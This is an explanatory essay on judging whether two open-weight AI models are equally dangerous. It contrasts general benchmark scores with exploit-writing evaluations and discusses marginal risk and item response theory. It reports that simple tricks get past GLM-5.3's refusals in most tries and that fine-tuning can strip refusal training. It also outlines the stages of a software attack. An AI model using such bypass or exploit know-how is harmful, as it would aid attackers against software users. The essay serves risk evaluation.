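# When two open-weight AI models are equally dangerous: benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities and safeguards compared

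## Why it matters whether two open-weight models are equally dangerous

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai released the AI models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 a few weeks apart. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, and GLM-5.3 scored 88.2. But on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in writing exploits (working code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants), GLM-5.3 solved 130 and Kimi K3 solved 70, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

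Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them and modify them. When a company publishes such a model, the company or its supporters often argue that the release adds little risk because people can already download a rival's comparable model. That argument can be sound, but only if the two models are comparable in whatever makes a model dangerous, and people disagree about what that is and how to measure it.

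### What open weights are

The weights of a model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, places ways of sharing a model on a scale. Towards one end are closed models, which stay on the company's servers while customers use them through an app or send requests from their own software. Further along are open-weight models, where customers get the file of weights itself. People often loosely call these models open source, but most developers keep back the training data and code needed to rebuild them.

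Five families of open-weight models dominate the discussion in late 2026: GLM from Z.ai, Kimi from Moonshot AI, Qwen from Alibaba, the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss, which the American company OpenAI released in August 2025. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Hedlin also cited a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

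Open weights let a university group study the internals of a model it could never afford to train, and let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). Few people in this debate object to openness itself, and the argument is mostly about what particular models can do.

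The developer of a dangerous open-weight model cannot take it back. If a company finds criminals using its closed model, it can patch the model, suspend the accounts or switch the model off. It can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant obstacle for casual misusers, but a motivated person who has kept a copy can still post it elsewhere. Restricting who may have the weights does not work well either. Meta released LLaMA 1 in March 2023 with restrictions on users that it could not enforce, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

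Copies also multiply quickly. Hugging Face at one point showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, and the same page listed 37 compressed versions and three that other people had trained further. Z.ai seems to have understood how much control it would lose by releasing the weights. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade-press article.

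### Which safeguards survive a release

Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. Developers can apply them at any point in a model's life, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the technical ones by stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. The stage matters a great deal for a model with public weights, because a safeguard that runs on the developer's servers doesn't cover copies run elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the usual safeguards depend on the developer keeping control. It is a joint work of Z.ai itself and the safety organisation Concordia AI, and the table draws mainly on it.

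| Safeguard | Where it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Before the model exists | Remains, though a user can hand the model the missing information |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | In the weights | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Checking who the users are | In the developer's service | Gone |
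| Screening requests and answers | In the developer's service | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds a filter |
| Watching for abuse and closing accounts | In the developer's service | Gone |
| Patching or withdrawing the model | In the developer's service | Gone for every existing copy |

In August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to GLM-5.3 to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the file that people download. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo refusal training, and that estimates of the risk that remains after safeguards are therefore much less certain for an open-weight model than for one available only through a company's interface.

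The largest models need expensive hardware and skilled people, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from removing these models' safeguards to concentrate among well-resourced groups. But they add that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it.

### Marginal risk

The argument that "a rival has already released something comparable" relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues gave this idea its standard form. In early 2024, the debate about open models included many demonstrations that a model could do something alarming, such as give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that such a demonstration proves little if the same information is on Wikipedia.

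Their method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then describes the risk and then the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, but the studies could not, on their own, show that open models had raised the risk.

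Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders had them too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models could learn to depict a specific person, could run on a phone, and had already caused documented harm.

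The verdict on flaw-hunting applies only to the time it was made. By September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. They judged that its release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a competing closed model. But Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences changed, and their method doesn't rule the conclusion out. Each release therefore needs a new assessment of marginal risk.

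The reasoning is easy to write down. Let *S* stand for all the models and tools that people can already get, and let *R*(*S*) be the risk of serious harm with those in circulation. The marginal risk of releasing a new model *m* is then

*R*(*S* + *m*) − *R*(*S*).

A developer who says that a rival has released something comparable is claiming that the rival's model is already in *S* and that *m* gives a malicious user nothing the rival's model does not. If both claims are true, the difference is close to zero, as the developer concludes, but the argument depends on the second claim.

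Two models can have identical average scores even if one is strong at hacking and weak at biology and the other is the reverse. If the hacking model is already public, releasing the biology model would give would-be makers of biological weapons help they did not have before, even though its average score is no higher. An attacker can pick a different model for each job, so the fair baseline in each domain is the best model people can already download for that domain, regardless of who made it or how it ranks overall.

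Developers use comparisons with existing models to help justify releasing new ones. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, a procedure they named malicious fine-tuning, and compared the result with other open-weight and closed models. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but did not substantially advance the frontier, and they wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release it. This is a far more demanding test of whether models are comparable than checking that they rank close together on a coding leaderboard, which a company might also cite to justify a release.

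Whether a model counts as comparable to existing ones also affects how much testing it gets. Tse and colleagues call the added risk of an open model "minimal" if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They propose the heaviest evaluation for models that exceed the closed frontier and only light measures for those well below it. Company safety policies and EU rules now include their own definitions of a comparable model. Yet Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing ones, much as Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024.

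*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that judging each open release against the previous one creates a slippery slope, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues also argue that small increases in risk add up. If evaluators accept any model up to 5% more dangerous than its predecessor, the tenth such release could be about 63% more dangerous than the original model, even though nobody approved a large increase. A closed model is also a poor baseline, because its provider can withdraw it, while an open-weight developer cannot withdraw released weights. The marginal-risk argument still holds where two models really are equally dangerous, because risk does not rise across a series of equal models. But the size of the tolerated difference, and how accurately anyone can measure it, matter more than they seem to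 in a single comparison.

### What the tests measure

A benchmark gives different models the same set of tasks and scores their answers by a fixed rule. Most scores that developers advertise come from benchmarks of general abilities, such as writing software, solving mathematics problems and answering science questions. Some indexes combine many of these scores into one number. Bengio and colleagues track the gap between open and closed models with an index that draws on 39 benchmarks.

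Tests of dangerous capabilities give a model the harmful task itself or a safe substitute. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It scores how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards taking control of the machine. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model attempts a whole attack. The AISI uses one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In biology, evaluators test practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 performed comparably on one such test in 2025.

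A model that can help with a harmful task may still refuse. Evaluators measure this by counting how often a model turns down harmful requests and how often simple tricks get past its refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Refusals can also distort a test of ability, because a model that declines a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. The AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), therefore switched off the protective systems around American closed models when they compared them with Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on the predecessor of GLM-5.3, separately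 rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, its hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its safeguards as mixed.

Two models have benchmark parity when they score about the same on general tests of coding, science, mathematics or knowledge. They have dangerous-capability parity when they give a malicious user about the same help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model's hazard profile is the fullest description, covering its dangerous abilities in each domain, how reliably and cheaply a person can use them, and how much its safeguards hinder that use. A model that completes an attack on every attempt has a different hazard profile from one that succeeds once in ten attempts. Two equally skilled models also have different profiles if one needs a rack of servers and the other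 runs on a laptop.

People who compare open-weight models disagree about how to judge whether two are equally dangerous. Some think general benchmark scores are a good enough guide, so models with matching scores pose about the same danger. Others think evaluators must test for dangerous skills directly and compare those results. A third group thinks evaluators should compare what each model can be turned into by someone who removes its safeguards and trains it further for harm.

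## The view that general benchmark scores are a good enough guide

A developer about to release an open-weight model usually has its scores on general tests of coding, science and mathematics before anyone has tested it for danger. People who think these scores are a good enough guide would not test it further. If the new model scores about the same as one already available to download, they conclude that releasing it adds almost no danger.

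People assume this more often than they argue for it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that open models had "caught up on capability and price", with the best of them three points behind the closed leader on a widely used general index. Mozilla was writing about what models can do for their users, but the same numbers become an argument about risk if equally capable models are assumed to be equally dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, comes closer to making that assumption. It argues that the hacking skills of recent general-purpose models follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. If danger rises steadily as models improve, a general score shows roughly how dangerous a model is. The trend is open to dispute, since AISI counted the April 2026 results of two of those models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in hacking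 ability it had seen.

### Why the scores might track danger

The best argument for the view is that dangerous and ordinary skills overlap. Writing an exploit and repairing ordinary software both require a model to read unfamiliar code, guess where it breaks, test the guess and try again when it fails. Similarly, a model can't help much with a failed experiment on a dangerous virus unless it knows a lot of ordinary biology. If developers raise general ability with more computing power and data, the dangerous skills should improve too.

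*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models with higher general benchmark scores also tended to score higher on questions about dangerous knowledge. The paper applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, to find the single weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. That mix accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores. The paper then compared each model's score on the mix with its results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for hacking. (The published figures have a minus sign because the paper counted ignorance of dangerous material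 as the better result.) For comparison, the paper cited a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

However, the models in that study ranged from half a billion parameters to hundreds of times that many. Almost any two tests will rank models similarly across such a range, just as almost any two school tests would rank pupils similarly if they ranged from six-year-olds to graduates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has newer figures with the same weakness. It compared pairs of general benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 when the two tests came from different categories, such as maths and coding. It warned that a wide span of release dates pushes such correlations up. A developer who points to a rival's model is usually comparing two models released a few months apart, and correlations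 across several generations of models are a poor guide to a difference that small.

CAISI's test results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model from November 2025, allow a narrower check, because all seven models in its table came out that year. SWE-Bench Verified is a general test in which models fix real software bugs, and CVE-Bench tests whether they can break into software through known flaws. The seven models ranked in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The exception was gpt-oss, which fixed fewer bugs than DeepSeek V3.1 (42.6% against 54.8%) but scored higher on both hacking tests in the table, CVE-Bench (42.2 against 36.7) and Cybench (49.5 against 40.0).

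General tests are also much easier to run. One of the maths tests that CAISI uses has 58 public questions with short answers. On ExploitBench, a model may exchange up to 300 messages for each browser flaw, and evaluators have to build a safe environment for it to work in. Models rarely refuse maths problems, so evaluators don't need the developer to switch off its protective systems.

General scores are a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick into harmful answers. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safe behaviour. Someone who relies on general scores can reply that this matters less for open weights, because a determined user can remove the refusals and use whatever ability the model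 has. But that reply works only if refusals are equally easy to remove from both models.

### How many tests become one number

People who compare models by general ability usually want one number for each model. A plain average of percentages works badly, because evaluators rarely run every model on every test, and 60% on a hard test can be a better result than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. Epoch AI and CAISI both handle these problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

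In the version that CAISI uses, each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of results, which for the GLM-5.2 assessment covered 15 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI presents the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9.

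Since 400 points change the odds of success by a factor of ten, a 200-point gap changes them by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. If the stronger model solves a task half the time, the weaker model's odds are 1 / 3.16, or 0.32, which is a 24% chance. If the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time, the weaker one's odds are 9 / 3.16, or 2.85, which is 74%. If the stronger model succeeds 98% of the time, its odds are 49 and the weaker one's are 15.5, which is 94%. With the same difference in ability, the weaker model trails by 26 percentage points on a medium task and only 4 on an easy one. On a maths test of 58 questions, 4 percentage points is two or three answers.

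CAISI (2026) found a gap of this size between Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It put Opus 4.6 at 999 points and V4 Pro at 800, each plus or minus about 30. Their percentage scores on the separate tests were as follows.

| Test | What it covers | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition maths | 92 | 97 |
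| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 94 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 60 | 44 |
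| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract visual puzzles | 63 | 46 |

A developer who reported only the first five rows could fairly claim that the models were equal, or that V4 Pro was slightly ahead. The gap shows up on tests where neither model is near the top. Even there it looks smaller than the factor of 3.16 suggests, because that factor applies to a single task. A benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which bring the two averages closer.

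When models score close to the maximum on a test, small details of how an evaluator runs it can affect scores more than differences in the models' abilities do. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on the same three maths tests, it used a short instruction on answer format that Z.ai had supplied. Without the instruction, scores were 5 to 10% lower, which is a bigger change than a 200-point gap in ability produces at a score of 98%.

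The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), was a collaboration with safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but Epoch AI runs the index independently and makes no claim about danger. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. To keep saturated tests from deciding a model's place, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

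Because slopes differ, the same gap in index points corresponds to different gaps in scores on different tests. If two models are eight points apart, roughly the distance between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026, and the better one scores 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the formula gives the weaker one about 35% on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and about 16% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on this kind of scale, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the statistical model behind the scale sets the size of the steps. The index is good for ranking models and for finding an earlier model with the same score, but it can't show how much more harm a user could do with a model that scores eight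 points higher.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers can also use the general indexes to estimate the lag, meaning the months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at about three months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no lag, as in mid-2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model on the index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January, while CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

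Part of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch AI considers an open-weight model to have plausibly caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, its estimate of the lag rose from four months to six.

The lag also depends on the date it is counted from, so two groups could agree on how good a model is and still publish different lags. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5 about eight months earlier. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which no closed model was significantly better. Suppose an open-weight model released in late April 2026 were exactly as good as GPT-5. It would be eight months behind by CAISI's method. Epoch AI would start counting in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores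 153 on the index to GPT-5's 150. The lag would be about five months, or less if that three-point lead fell within the margin of error.

The groups also used different tests and, in part, different models. Epoch AI's average covers the best open-weight model on each day from January to May, and Epoch AI had not yet scored V4 Pro. CAISI tested one model on nine benchmarks chosen in advance, two of which were not public, and gave equal weight to five domains, one of them hacking. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on its own servers, whereas Epoch AI has run some open models through commercial hosting services. The choice of host can greatly affect scores. According to The Decoder, a news site, Epoch AI found that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosting companies and under 40% with others, because of faults such as cut-off answers.

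More recently, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that, on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Estimates of the overall lag therefore range from about three to eight months, depending on the model and the method. When a developer uses a general score to call its model comparable to a rival's, the result can depend as much on the method as on the model.

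### The objection that public scores are inflated

A public benchmark stops measuring ability well once its questions leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also inflate scores without a leak, by repeatedly adjusting a model until it does well on the tests buyers look at. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize harder for the public ones, and that its index may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models that were two months old, but on CAISI's broader set of tests it was about as capable as closed models that were eight months old.

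Z.ai made a similar claim when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, describing its coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" for a similar amount of computation. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Opus 4.6 in CAISI's April tests. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, only four points behind Opus 4.6.

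We would expect this pattern if public tests overstate the open model's ability, but it doesn't prove contamination. Rewriting a whole program is a different job from fixing one bug, and GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at it. Nobody outside CAISI can check the questions. The result does show that Z.ai's claim is wrong for at least one kind of ordinary software work.

People who favour general scores can reasonably reply that the inflated scores are a fault of particular tests, which better tests would correct without measuring dangerous skills. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 don't test weapons or hacking skills, yet they showed a gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 that the maths tests did not. A careful general measure can also give a result close to that of a test of a dangerous skill. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with one closed model for overall ability and another for hacking, and the two came out only two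 months apart. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking, close to the six months that Epoch AI's stricter rule gave for general ability. CAISI's figures are weaker support than they seem, though, because hacking tests made up a fifth of the overall score in the V4 Pro evaluation.

Better tests also lack some of the advantages of general scores. A test stays uncontaminated only if its developers keep the questions private, so the public has to trust the few groups that hold them. Good tests are also scarce. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed another batch of benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and could not judge four others because too little information about them had been published.

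How much better tests could strengthen this view depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component explained about half the variation across benchmarks, and offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The essay also found a weaker second component, on which Claude models stood out as good at acting as agents but less good at vision and advanced maths, and took this as slight evidence for the contingent world. If the contingent explanation is right, a developer could pay for extra training in writing exploits, or leave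 biology out, and hardly change the general score.

The essay suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, to see whether the scores still follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch AI has since built a test that comes fairly close, in which models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones on this test, compared with four months on the general index. We would expect a longer lag on an unusual task if developers of open-weight models concentrate on the tasks they know people will test, but this is weak evidence because the test uses only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture.

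## The view that dangerous skills must be compared directly

The government bodies that test AI models in Britain and the United States give them hacking tasks rather than estimating how well they can hack from how well they code. CAISI rates hacking separately from overall ability, as it did for GLM-5.2. AISI has a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI also runs cyber ranges, which test a whole attack.

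GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the short tasks, but only as good as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on the ranges. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

People who favour direct tests point out that a coding score is only indirect evidence of what attackers can already do, and that evaluators who can measure hacking itself don't need to guess. But hacking involves several skills, and evaluators still have to decide which to test.

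### The stages of an attack

An attack on software usually goes through several stages. The attacker first finds a flaw, such as a place where a program can write more data than it has room for, and then works out an input that triggers the flaw. Often the program simply crashes, which can take a service offline but does not let the attacker in. To get further, the attacker has to turn the error into control over the program's memory, so that they can read or change the parts they choose. In the last stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker makes the program run their own commands.

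Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, worried about the model's abilities in the later stages. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned about its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine those into a complete attack.

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, tests the crash stage. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. It therefore already knows roughly what to look for, although Z.ai presents CyberGym as a test of finding flaws and Reuters described it in much the same way. Success depends heavily on how much information the model gets. *GLM-5.3: new post-training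 and cyber benchmarks* (2026), by the Italian software company noze, notes that the older model GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Crashes are also much more common than useful discoveries. When the CyberGym researchers let AI agents search for new flaws, they got 759 crashes and, after checking by hand, confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

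ExploitGym tests the last stage. It uses real flaws in the V8 browser engine, the core of the Linux operating system and ordinary programs, and the model succeeds only if it achieves arbitrary code execution. The test switches off the standard protections that make exploits harder to write. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the test's creators think 60 to 70% of the flaws can lead to arbitrary code execution, so a perfect hacker would score about 65%.

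ExploitBench leaves the standard protections on and uses 41 V8 flaws, all known or strongly suspected to allow arbitrary code execution. A model earns up to 16 points for successive abilities, grouped into five tiers, from causing a crash through reading and writing memory to running its own code. Two models that both fail to complete an exploit can therefore get quite different scores.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

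Z.ai's model card compares GLM-5.3 with seven other models on 16 tests. The table below shows five of the eight models and six of the tests. DeepSWE and the two versions of Terminal-Bench test coding and related computer work. The ExploitGym column gives the number of tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour limit, and the other columns are percentages.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
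|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, closed) | 88.8 | 72.7 | 34.6 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 293 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed) | 88.0 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 247 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 66.9 | 28.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 67.5 | 17.4 (probably) | 80.0 | 32.2 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 46.2 | 4.6 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 39 |

Only half of the 16 tests in Z.ai's table have a score for every model. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has six scores for eight models, and the 17.4 is probably Kimi K3's. Reuters and Z.ai also disagree about whose scores appear in the Fable 5 row. Baptista and Chen reported the CyberGym and ExploitBench figures as those of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

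GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are less than a point apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, so they have benchmark parity by those scores. But they are 4.5 points apart on CyberGym and 22 points apart on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 solved nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as Kimi K3.

Moonshot AI planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026, a month before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's. Z.ai could have used the coding scores, but not the exploit scores, to argue that GLM-5.3 added little because people could already download Kimi K3.

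The size of the ExploitGym gap depends partly on speed, because Z.ai set the limit in hours. It converted each model's output into time using the model's typical speed, which it put at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) In six hours, GLM-5.3 could therefore produce up to about 2.5 million tokens and Kimi K3 only about 860,000. GLM-5.3 can produce about 830,000 in two hours, so its two-hour result is the fairer match for Kimi K3's six-hour one. GLM-5.3 still leads, by 105 tasks to 70, but its lead shrinks from 86% to 50%. This correction is rough because the limits also cover time spent running programs. Speed matters to attackers too, but it depends on the hardware as well as the model, and a criminal with better servers could run Kimi K3 faster.

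ExploitBench limits the number of exchanges, not the time, so speed makes no difference there. Z.ai's notes describe running only GLM-5.3 on that test. Its figures for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match, to the decimal place, those that The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gave from the joint AISI and CAISI test in July, so Z.ai probably took them from there. If so, Kimi K3's low score is more credible because it doesn't come from a competitor's test, but the 22-point gap compares runs by two different teams.

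### What other groups found

In the July test, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. The institutes gave Kimi K3's hacking rating a wider margin of error than other models' because it came from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

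More groups have tested GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues reported. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own results on 30 October, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, compared the figures. On ExploitBench's 16-point scale, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 (about 52%) in the Japanese institute's tests, about 8.70 (about 54%) in Z.ai's and about 9.8 (about 61%) in CAISI's. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute made only one, which may account for much of the difference.

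All three scores are far above Kimi K3's 32%. The Japanese set-up does not seem to have inflated scores, since it gave GLM-5.2 21%, slightly below the 24% that AISI and CAISI had found. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, arbitrary code execution, on seven flaws in the Japanese test, and on an eighth it gained control over which instruction the program would run next. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the top tier on one flaw, and GLM-5.2 on none.

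In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, an article on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb. If the attempts were independent, two equally skilled models would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the difference gives no reason to think Mythos Preview is better.

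The results on ExploitBench are less even. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points with occasional hints from a human, and 9.55 without them. With hints, it reached the top tier on 21 flaws. GLM-5.3's average in the Japanese test is not far behind, but it reached the top tier on only eight. Some of that difference may be due to the number of attempts each model had. Still, whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview seems to depend on the test and on whether one counts partial progress or finished exploits.

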